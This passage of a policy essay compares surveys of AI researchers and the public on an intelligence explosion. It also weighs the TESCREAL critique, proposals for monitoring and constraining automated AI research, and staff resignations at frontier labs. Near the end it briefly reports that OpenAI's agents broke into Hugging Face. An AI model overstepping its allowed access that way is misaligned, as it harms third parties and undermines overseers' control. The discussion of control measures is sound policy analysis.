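Many of the doubters preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. The study's summary says that almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the detailed results only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Both can be true, because a person may want reports and thresholds together. The study therefore shows that few researchers object to transparency, but not that most would choose it over thresholds.

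Transparency also has more of these problems than it seems to. A company that must report its progress in automating research needs a definition of progress, and somebody has to check the report. Transparency does let people put off deciding when to act, but they still have to decide eventually.

A researcher can dread an intelligence explosion and still think that a fixed threshold is a bad way to prevent one, so opposing red lines doesn't imply wanting an explosion.

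### How far the interviews can be trusted

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed are not a random sample. Ten of the 25 were found through other participants or professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI alignment researchers. This probably made the group more worried than researchers in general, although the interviewers also looked for people who disagreed with other participants.

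Severin Field alone worked out the categories from the transcripts, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare with his. For four of the questions, including those on risk and red lines, the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the participants' answers. The counts also depend partly on what came up in conversation. For example, the study's summary lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the topic appears in only six transcripts.

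Nobody asked participants whether an intelligence explosion would be desirable, which is the main weakness of this evidence for distinguishing what they forecast from what they endorse. The nearest question was whether they or their colleagues were worried or excited about AI that speeds up AI research. Field and colleagues give detailed counts of the worries but none of the excitement. An optional question was about a treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, but opposing it doesn't show that someone wants an intelligence explosion, since they may just think the treaty would fail.

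### What AI researchers said in larger numbers

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They gave some respondents a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. It said that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. They then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

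The median answer was 41 to 60 per cent, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. A person can agree with the argument and still doubt that an explosion will happen, because the argument claims only that the loop *could* cause one. Other respondents gave a median 20 per cent chance of explosive progress within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years.

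Grace and colleagues also came close to asking about preferences. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Share of researchers who preferred | Somewhat | Much | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster pace | 22.8% | 15.6% | 38.4% |
| A slower pace | 29.9% | 4.8% | 34.7% |
| The same pace as now | – | – | 26.9% |

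Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the fear that a rival will get ahead, so the answers are closer to what people want than to what they think competition requires. But "much faster" doesn't necessarily mean an intelligence explosion, since it would also describe a doubling of the pace.

The survey also shows that people can expect AI to turn out well without wanting it sooner. About 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, and about 62 per cent did not choose a faster pace, so at least about 30 per cent must have been in both groups. One reason may be that nearly half of the optimists also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent or more.

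The wording of such questions strongly affects the answers. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Katja Grace also publicly favours slowing AI down, and only 15 per cent of the researchers she contacted took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction as everyone else, 5 per cent. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

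### Higher expectations, mixed feelings

More recent surveys mostly collect forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. At the end of 2025 it devoted a round to the idea that AI-driven research might cause an explosion of capabilities. In that round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel predicted benchmark scores, hiring, company valuations and the growth of data centres. The median expert expected AI to reach 33 per cent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

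The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected its report of an earlier result after readers pointed out a mistake. Panellists had seemed to put the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 at 23 per cent, but the question had asked them to predict what the panel would later say.

In April and May 2026 the panel estimated when AGI would arrive, here meaning AI that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's estimate as 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Experts expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than the public did. Among experts, 57.5 per cent thought that AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared with 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and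 42 per cent of the public.

Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the panel or the public. In August 2026 the company surveyed 1,334 of them, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91 per cent of the staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. By September the public's share had risen to 44 per cent.

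The median Anthropic staff member expected AI to be able to do 95 per cent of the work of building a new AI model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*. This is close to what an intelligence explosion requires, but if people still did the last 5 per cent, development could go no faster than twenty times its present speed.

TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* points out that Anthropic staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now but differ about its future. About a quarter of each group thought that a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. The gap therefore probably does not come from staff knowing more about current models. The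 article also notes that Anthropic has a commercial interest in high expectations, although this does not show that individual employees were insincere.

People who expect more from AI are not consistently more hopeful or more fearful. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who expected more from AI than the public did were also more hopeful. But the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clearer path to automated research than academics did, and worried about it more. Most of Anthropic's staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12 per cent by 2030, up from 4.2 per cent now, but they also expected very fast economic growth. Some of this difference comes from the questions, since a person can think AI will do good overall and still fear a particular use of it.

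### A public that wants caution

American pollsters have asked more directly about the pace of AI, though usually not about an intelligence explosion. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* report surveys by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey from December 2025. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the latest survey, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

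| Poll | For slowing down or taking care | For speed |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2023 | 72% would slow AI development | 8% would speed it up |
| TIME, June 2024 | 50% would use America's lead to stop any country building a powerful AI system | 23% would build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% want careful development | About 20% want rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China |
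| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say it is too slow |

Some of the poll questions are worded in a way that favours caution, because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose it. The October 2026 poll is fairer because it let respondents say the pace was about right, and 27 per cent did. But under every wording, only a minority want faster progress. In 2023, 8 per cent of voters wanted it, compared with 38 per cent of AI researchers.

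About eight in ten adults in the October poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the argument "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it," a version of the inevitability argument.

But people who want AI to slow down may not be thinking about an intelligence explosion. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, job loss was the most common fear in every state. Fear of a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

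In the same survey, 48 per cent of respondents chose curing diseases such as cancer as one of their three greatest hopes for AI. People usually cite this benefit as a reason to hurry, but many Americans evidently want both the cures and a slower pace. Pollsters have not asked them how long they would be willing to wait.

### The missing question

None of these studies asked people whether they would want an intelligence explosion. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute specifically on AI that speeds up AI research, but asked its eight experts and ten superforecasters only to predict the acceleration and its effects on society. The 2024 poll comes closest. It asked voters whether the United States should race to build powerful AI. But a country could win that race without letting AI systems design their own successors, and voters might answer differently if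 the question made this clear.

A better survey would give all respondents the same definition of an intelligence explosion and ask each of them how likely one is, whether they would want one, and whether they are working to bring one about. Researchers could then count how many people give each combination of answers, instead of guessing from separate samples. The survey should also ask what conditions people would attach to an intelligence explosion.

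Surveys should ask people whether they want an intelligence explosion in two scenarios. In the first, every developer would stop if the respondent wanted them to, much as Grace and colleagues assumed that a change of pace would affect all projects equally. In the second, rivals would continue regardless. If many more people chose to go ahead in the second scenario, the difference would measure how much support for an explosion comes from fear of rivals. Employees of AI companies would be the most useful people to ask, and Anthropic collected answers from more than 1,300 of its own in four days.

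## What changes in the AI safety debate when forecast and commitment are kept apart?

Some critics of the AI industry think that nobody can separate the forecast from the commitment, because the people who expect superintelligence and the people who build it belong to one movement. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case for this in a 2024 paper. They call the movement TESCREAL, after seven sets of ideas:

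- **Transhumanism**, the project of enhancing human beings with technology
- **Extropianism**, the optimistic movement to which Mark Plus belonged
- **Singularitarianism**
- **Cosmism**, a close relative of extropianism
- **Rationalism**, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning
- **Effective altruism**, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible
- **Longtermism**, the view that effects on the distant future matter enormously in ethics

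If Gebru and Torres are right, Yudkowsky and Sam Altman disagree only within a shared worldview, and anyone who expects an intelligence explosion has probably absorbed some of it.

### The case for one movement

Gebru and Torres asked which ideas drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read what the leading figures had written, collected investigative reporting on who funded whom, and compared both with histories of eugenics. They concluded that all seven sets of ideas go back to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and that the same people still move between them. They also found a shared belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, and great influence in the technology industry.

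Gebru and Torres call the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction "two sides of the same coin". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and the accelerationists who oppose them have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Gebru and Torres also argue that warnings about extinction help companies that build AGI, which can call themselves safety organisations and so avoid responsibility for the harm their present products do. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) similarly calls longtermism the main ideological instrument of "reputation-laundering" by big AI companies.

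The evidence for common origins is good. An Extropian coined the word "singularitarian", and before founding the rationalist movement, Yudkowsky ran the institute that gave the word an activist meaning. The link to eugenics matters to Gebru and Torres's moral case, but it does little to explain why a company today automates its research.

There is also good evidence of shared funding. Fortune (2020) reported that the investor Jaan Tallinn funded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and was an early backer of OpenAI. Elon Musk funded both Bostrom's institute and OpenAI. The same donors paid for warnings about superintelligence and for a company that now wants to automate AI research. But their gifts explain less about today's race. AI companies now spend more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo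 programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Investors who want a return can supply money on that scale, whatever they think about transhumanism.

According to The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and Altman has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares' book calls his warnings "intoxicating" and names Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, in connection with them.

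This supports Gebru and Torres's claim that these ideas helped start the race. But it also shows that people can share the forecast without sharing the commitment. When OpenAI began in 2015, Yudkowsky had believed for thirteen years that nobody was ready to build such a machine. Its founders accepted much of his forecast but acted against his advice.

Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works towards AGI shares the ideology. This makes their claim more plausible, but it also allows another explanation of the race. People with strong beliefs about superintelligence may have founded some of the companies, while competition now drives both those companies and others whose founders had no such beliefs.

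The charge is strongest against people who predict what they are building. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, objects that leading figures in AI treat AGI as inevitable. It quotes Sam Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Because Altman runs OpenAI, this is partly an announcement of plans, which it would not be if an outside observer said it. So when the chief executive of an AI company predicts an intelligence explosion, it makes sense to ask what the company is doing to cause it.

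### Do people who want AI stopped fit the description?

Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, replies that people can share premises without sharing an ideology. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who blames people who delay AI for deaths among the sick and the starving. Both men think that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars, but Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause and Andreessen wants to go faster. Republicans and Democrats likewise both believe in elections, but this doesn't help predict how they will vote.

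Brennan also notes that many people accept only some of the seven ideas. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thought AI might kill everybody within thirty years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, although Torres thinks it is a long way off. They disagree about what future would be worth having. Torres wants *Homo sapiens* to survive for its own sake. Yudkowsky has said that he would mind being replaced by a worse organism but not by a better one, and he would count humanity's technologically altered descendants as humanity. Torres points out that by this definition our species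 could die out without "human extinction" occurring.

Torres also quotes a 2024 report in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic". Torres therefore treats the campaign for a halt as a delay on the way to the same goal, and wants a permanent ban instead. This fairly describes what Yudkowsky and Soares endorse. But Torres also writes that they want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", which is misleading. They want it only once people know how to build it safely, and they have suggested that people may need to wait eighty years. Since they are campaigning against building it within most readers' lifetimes, they are not committed to building it in any sense that matters to those readers.

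The description fits other opponents of superintelligence even less well. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, calls building it immoral. Geoffrey Hinton came to his fears through decades of research on neural networks, and most Americans who want AI to slow down have presumably never heard of cosmism.

Torres is also a counterexample. Torres thinks superintelligence would be fatal and wants nobody ever to build it, which means accepting part of Yudkowsky's forecast and rejecting everything he hopes for. Brennan argues that a worldwide ban probably needs some threat of force behind it, a criticism that applies equally to Torres and Yudkowsky. Brennan thinks Torres should admit this instead of criticising only Yudkowsky for it.

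### Dismissing a forecast because its holders once hoped for it

Other critics make the opposite mistake of concluding that a singularity will not happen because many believers wanted it to. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* assumes that there is no rational evidence for a singularity and tries to explain its "apostles". Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, traces Yudkowsky's fears to an obsession with death and the dread of a technological god. The journalist John Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, attributes the belief partly to rich men's wish not to grow old and die. He used to find the believers funny, but now he finds their political power frightening.

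They may be right about the motives, since Yudkowsky himself wrote that he hoped to end death. But a wish to live forever cannot explain why he kept the forecast after 2002, when he decided that the most likely result was that everyone would die. Watkins can reply that fear replaced hope, but an explanation that works equally well for people who want an event and people who dread it does not help us judge whether the event will happen.

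A forecaster's motives and record matter when we have to rely on the forecaster's judgement. According to Torres, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and later predicted that his own institute would build a superintelligence in about 2008 or 2010. These predictions are good reasons to ignore his dates, but poor reasons to ignore Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which do not depend on him and which other people can check. As David Shariatmadari writes in his Guardian review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, quoted by Currier (2025) in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, it is possible to be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

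Much of the current evidence lies between these cases, since outsiders have to trust Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research Claude does. Anthropic gains if the figures impress investors and loses if they alarm regulators, so outsiders cannot tell from its interests whether the figures are too high or too low.

Horgan also argues, without appealing to motives, that science has made little headway against cancer or mental illness since 2008, despite talk of acceleration. This is a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would soon cure diseases, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI can speed up AI research, where a company can test a new idea in hours.

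### How the cause determines the policy

Once we stop treating a forecast of an intelligence explosion as a sign of what the forecaster wants, we can ask what they think would cause one. People who want the same outcome may need different policies, depending on the answer.

If an intelligence explosion requires a deliberate step, such as a company's decision to let AI systems plan and train their own successors without supervision, governments could prohibit that step. Only a few companies could take it, and their managers would know they were doing so.

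If ordinary competition is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, lawmakers have no single act to forbid. Each company can truthfully say it is only improving its tools. Governments would have to measure how fast the whole industry was moving and slow all the leading companies together, since any company that slowed down alone would lose ground.

If an explosion might start unnoticed, any rule that takes effect at the start will come too late, so people would have to prepare beforehand. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one dose at a time. The vaccine factories must therefore be built before a dangerous virus appears.

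The main proposals rest on different assumptions about the cause:

| Proposal | When it works best | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Somebody must choose to build it, and others can see them doing so | A company could get there through automated research before anyone applied the ban |
| Red line on self-improvement | Inspectors can recognise the dangerous step in advance | Nobody has a precise and measurable definition of that step |
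| Visibility into AI research | The warning signs exist but only companies can see them | Information does not slow anything down |
| Steering and constraint | Competition drives the process, and governments can slow all the leaders at once | Needs checks that rivals trust, and governments could abuse the powers |
| Adaptation | The process may start unnoticed or prove impossible to stop | Does nothing to make an explosion less likely |

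The ban at the top of the table may also be meant for a world in which people build superintelligence by accident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt and for international monitoring of even small stocks of AI chips. They would not need such wide monitoring if they thought that only a deliberate project could succeed. The Statement on Superintelligence proposes no such monitoring, so it depends much more on somebody recognising superintelligence before it exists.

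Red lines fall between a ban and a speed limit. Field and colleagues' interviewees objected that precise lines stop matching the danger and vague ones cannot be checked. Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty. They call it "tricky" to determine when an intelligence explosion has begun and leave the question to future work.

Companies are already automating research in small steps, largely out of public view, so ordinary competition could probably start an intelligence explosion before outsiders noticed. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would still be worth having because it would rule out the most reckless version, but it would not be enough, since a company could get most of the way to full autonomy without breaking it.

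### A forecast shared by people who disagree

Chan and colleagues' paper has an unlikely group of 22 authors. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek works for both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. The other authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence; Daniel Eth of the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Richard Sutton but endorses a much less relaxed view than Sutton's of what may be coming.

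These people agree that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and that governments are not ready. They clearly disagree about whether to pursue one, since some of them run the research programmes that others want to restrain. If forecasting an explosion committed them to pursuing it, they could hardly have written the paper together.

The first of their three priorities is visibility. Companies use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them, and existing reporting laws either leave out this use or do not say what companies must report. Chan and colleagues want standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, and what part AI systems play in important research decisions. They also want to know how each company divides its spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, because economists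 need those figures to estimate r properly. Governments could also place auditors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations.

Quarterly reports may not be enough. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, if AI did all the research and met no obstacles, software quality would rise by about half in the first three months, but about tenfold between the fourteenth month and the seventeenth. With a fixed timetable, regulators would learn least when they most needed to know what was happening, so the reports should become more frequent as progress speeds up.

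The second priority is to steer and constrain AI development. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Such a limit would stop the loop from accelerating, but a fixed cut in computing power would not. Chan and colleagues also suggest the option of pausing particular research projects in data centres, keeping automated research on networks cut off from the internet, and developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them. Countries should also make clear how they would respond if a rival began to scale up automated research, because a state that feared a decisive defeat might attack first.

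These powers are open to abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except a favoured one. A company close to the rule-makers could also shape the thresholds to suit itself, and four of the paper's authors work at such companies. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason for people without a stake in the industry to set the thresholds.

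Adaptation comes third and includes emergency plans for losing control of AI, help for government offices to use AI safely, and rules that stop a government from using AI to escape legal limits. Courts, watchdogs and citizens would also need good AI tools of their own to detect abuses. Many of these safeguards take years to build.

The paper wins broad agreement partly by not answering the hardest question, which is when to slow or stop AI development. It asks governments to "consider" a long list of measures and to weigh the risks of an explosion against what would be lost by delaying its benefits. Bengio and Pachocki seem unlikely to choose the same moment to act, but visibility is useful whichever of them is right. A government needs it to enforce a ban, limit the speed of development, or know when to start an emergency plan, and a government that concluded there was no danger would need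 it to justify doing nothing.

### What should "recursive self-improvement" cover?

Any rule about recursive self-improvement needs to define it. Toby Ord's broad definition covers even a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug in Anthropic's training code. A law that used this definition to ban self-improvement would forbid most of what AI companies do, and a critic who used it could accuse nearly everybody in the industry of pursuing an intelligence explosion.

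Dean Ball tries to prevent this by distinguishing weak recursion, where AI helps people build better AI, from strong recursion, where AI develops its successor by itself. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that, as far as anyone knows, no technology has achieved strong recursion. Even people do not do it, since each generation adds to what the next one knows but does not design its children's brains.

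After METR published its study of Anthropic, Ball writes, some people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill. He thinks they were reacting to weak recursion as if it were strong, though he also says that people with their worldview have been right about a lot so far. He has a point about the words, since using a tool to make a better tool does not commit anyone to runaway improvement. People who treat the two as the same will find it hard to persuade engineers who use such tools every day.

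But Ball's distinction is about who does the planning, and an intelligence explosion is about speed. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion needs "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This can happen with people in charge or without them:

| | Progress slows when outside inputs stop growing | Progress keeps accelerating anyway |
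|---|---|---|
| **People plan the research** | Ordinary tool use, however heavy | An explosion that people direct, at least formally |
| **AI plans the research** | Autonomous research that fades | An explosion without human direction |

Ball thinks Anthropic is in the top left-hand cell, because investors are paying for more and more computing power. A law against strong recursion would cover the bottom row. It would miss the top right-hand cell, where managers still approve every plan but progress is too fast for them to judge what they are approving. Ball wants audits because he expects weak recursion to bring rapid progress, but his two categories don't specify how fast is too fast. A sensible law would therefore need one test for who makes the decisions and another for the rate of progress.

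The two tests also help show what a company is committed to. Automating routine coding does not commit a company to an intelligence explosion. Planning to let AI choose the research, or planning for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, comes much closer.

### Is working at a frontier company a commitment?

Individual employees face the same problem. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that drew more than 125 million views.

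Coxon thinks Anthropic's safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what would happen as the race got tighter. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left after only four months, before any of his shares vested. The usual suspicion that people talk up the dangers of AI to raise a company's value therefore doesn't apply to him, though four months is a short time to judge a company.

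Coxon objects mainly to the inevitability argument. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as saying that his colleagues "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He calls this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He would prefer agreements between companies, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

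Anthropic's leaders say they want coordination too. In July, Dario Amodei and Pachocki signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that industry and governments might need the option to buy time, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Coxon and his former employers therefore differ mostly over what to do until an agreement exists, since Anthropic keeps building and Coxon thinks nobody should.

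Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic. He considers present models low-risk and worries about a superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement.

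Coxon and Hubinger made much the same forecast while working at the same company, but only Coxon resigned. Their jobs explain part of the difference. Coxon's work made models more capable, and his resignation ended that contribution. Hubinger's work is meant to find out whether models are safe, and if he left, the company might carry on at the same speed with less safety research.

Taking a job at a frontier company is not a commitment to an intelligence explosion, if commitment means acting in order to bring one about. Many employees want to do good research, make models safer, or earn a salary. But they may still contribute to an explosion, and people can be responsible for contributions they foresee but do not intend. An employee who says "I don't want an intelligence explosion" therefore hasn't settled whether their work contributes to one. This also applies to safety researchers because,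 as Ball points out, work on alignment can also make models more capable.

Bengio thinks employees who are concerned about safety should quit. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, and he had already said in April that it was absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. In favor of his view, a large group of departing researchers would be hard to replace and would send the public a stronger signal than a single resignation. Staying also has a drawback that employees may overlook, because companies use the presence of worried experts as evidence of responsible conduct.

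On the other hand, the people who stay may be the only ones who can see what is going on. Chan and colleagues say that much of the evidence about an explosion will exist only inside the companies, and METR relied on interviews with Anthropic's staff. If everyone who worried about safety left, an embedded auditor would have fewer people to talk to, and managers would hear fewer objections. Leaving would also do little to slow a company whose models already carry out much of the research.

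Employees' influence depends partly on how many of them are worried. Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said that researchers can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour and have no reliable way to align them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By 24 November, Axios was reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer thought their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought further work would solve the problem, and others wanted training to stop.

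Staff were also discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. That would protect the public from criminal misuse, but it would do nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the models a company uses for its own research would drive it. Employees who fear an explosion would have to object to that internal use while their companies still needed them to do the research.
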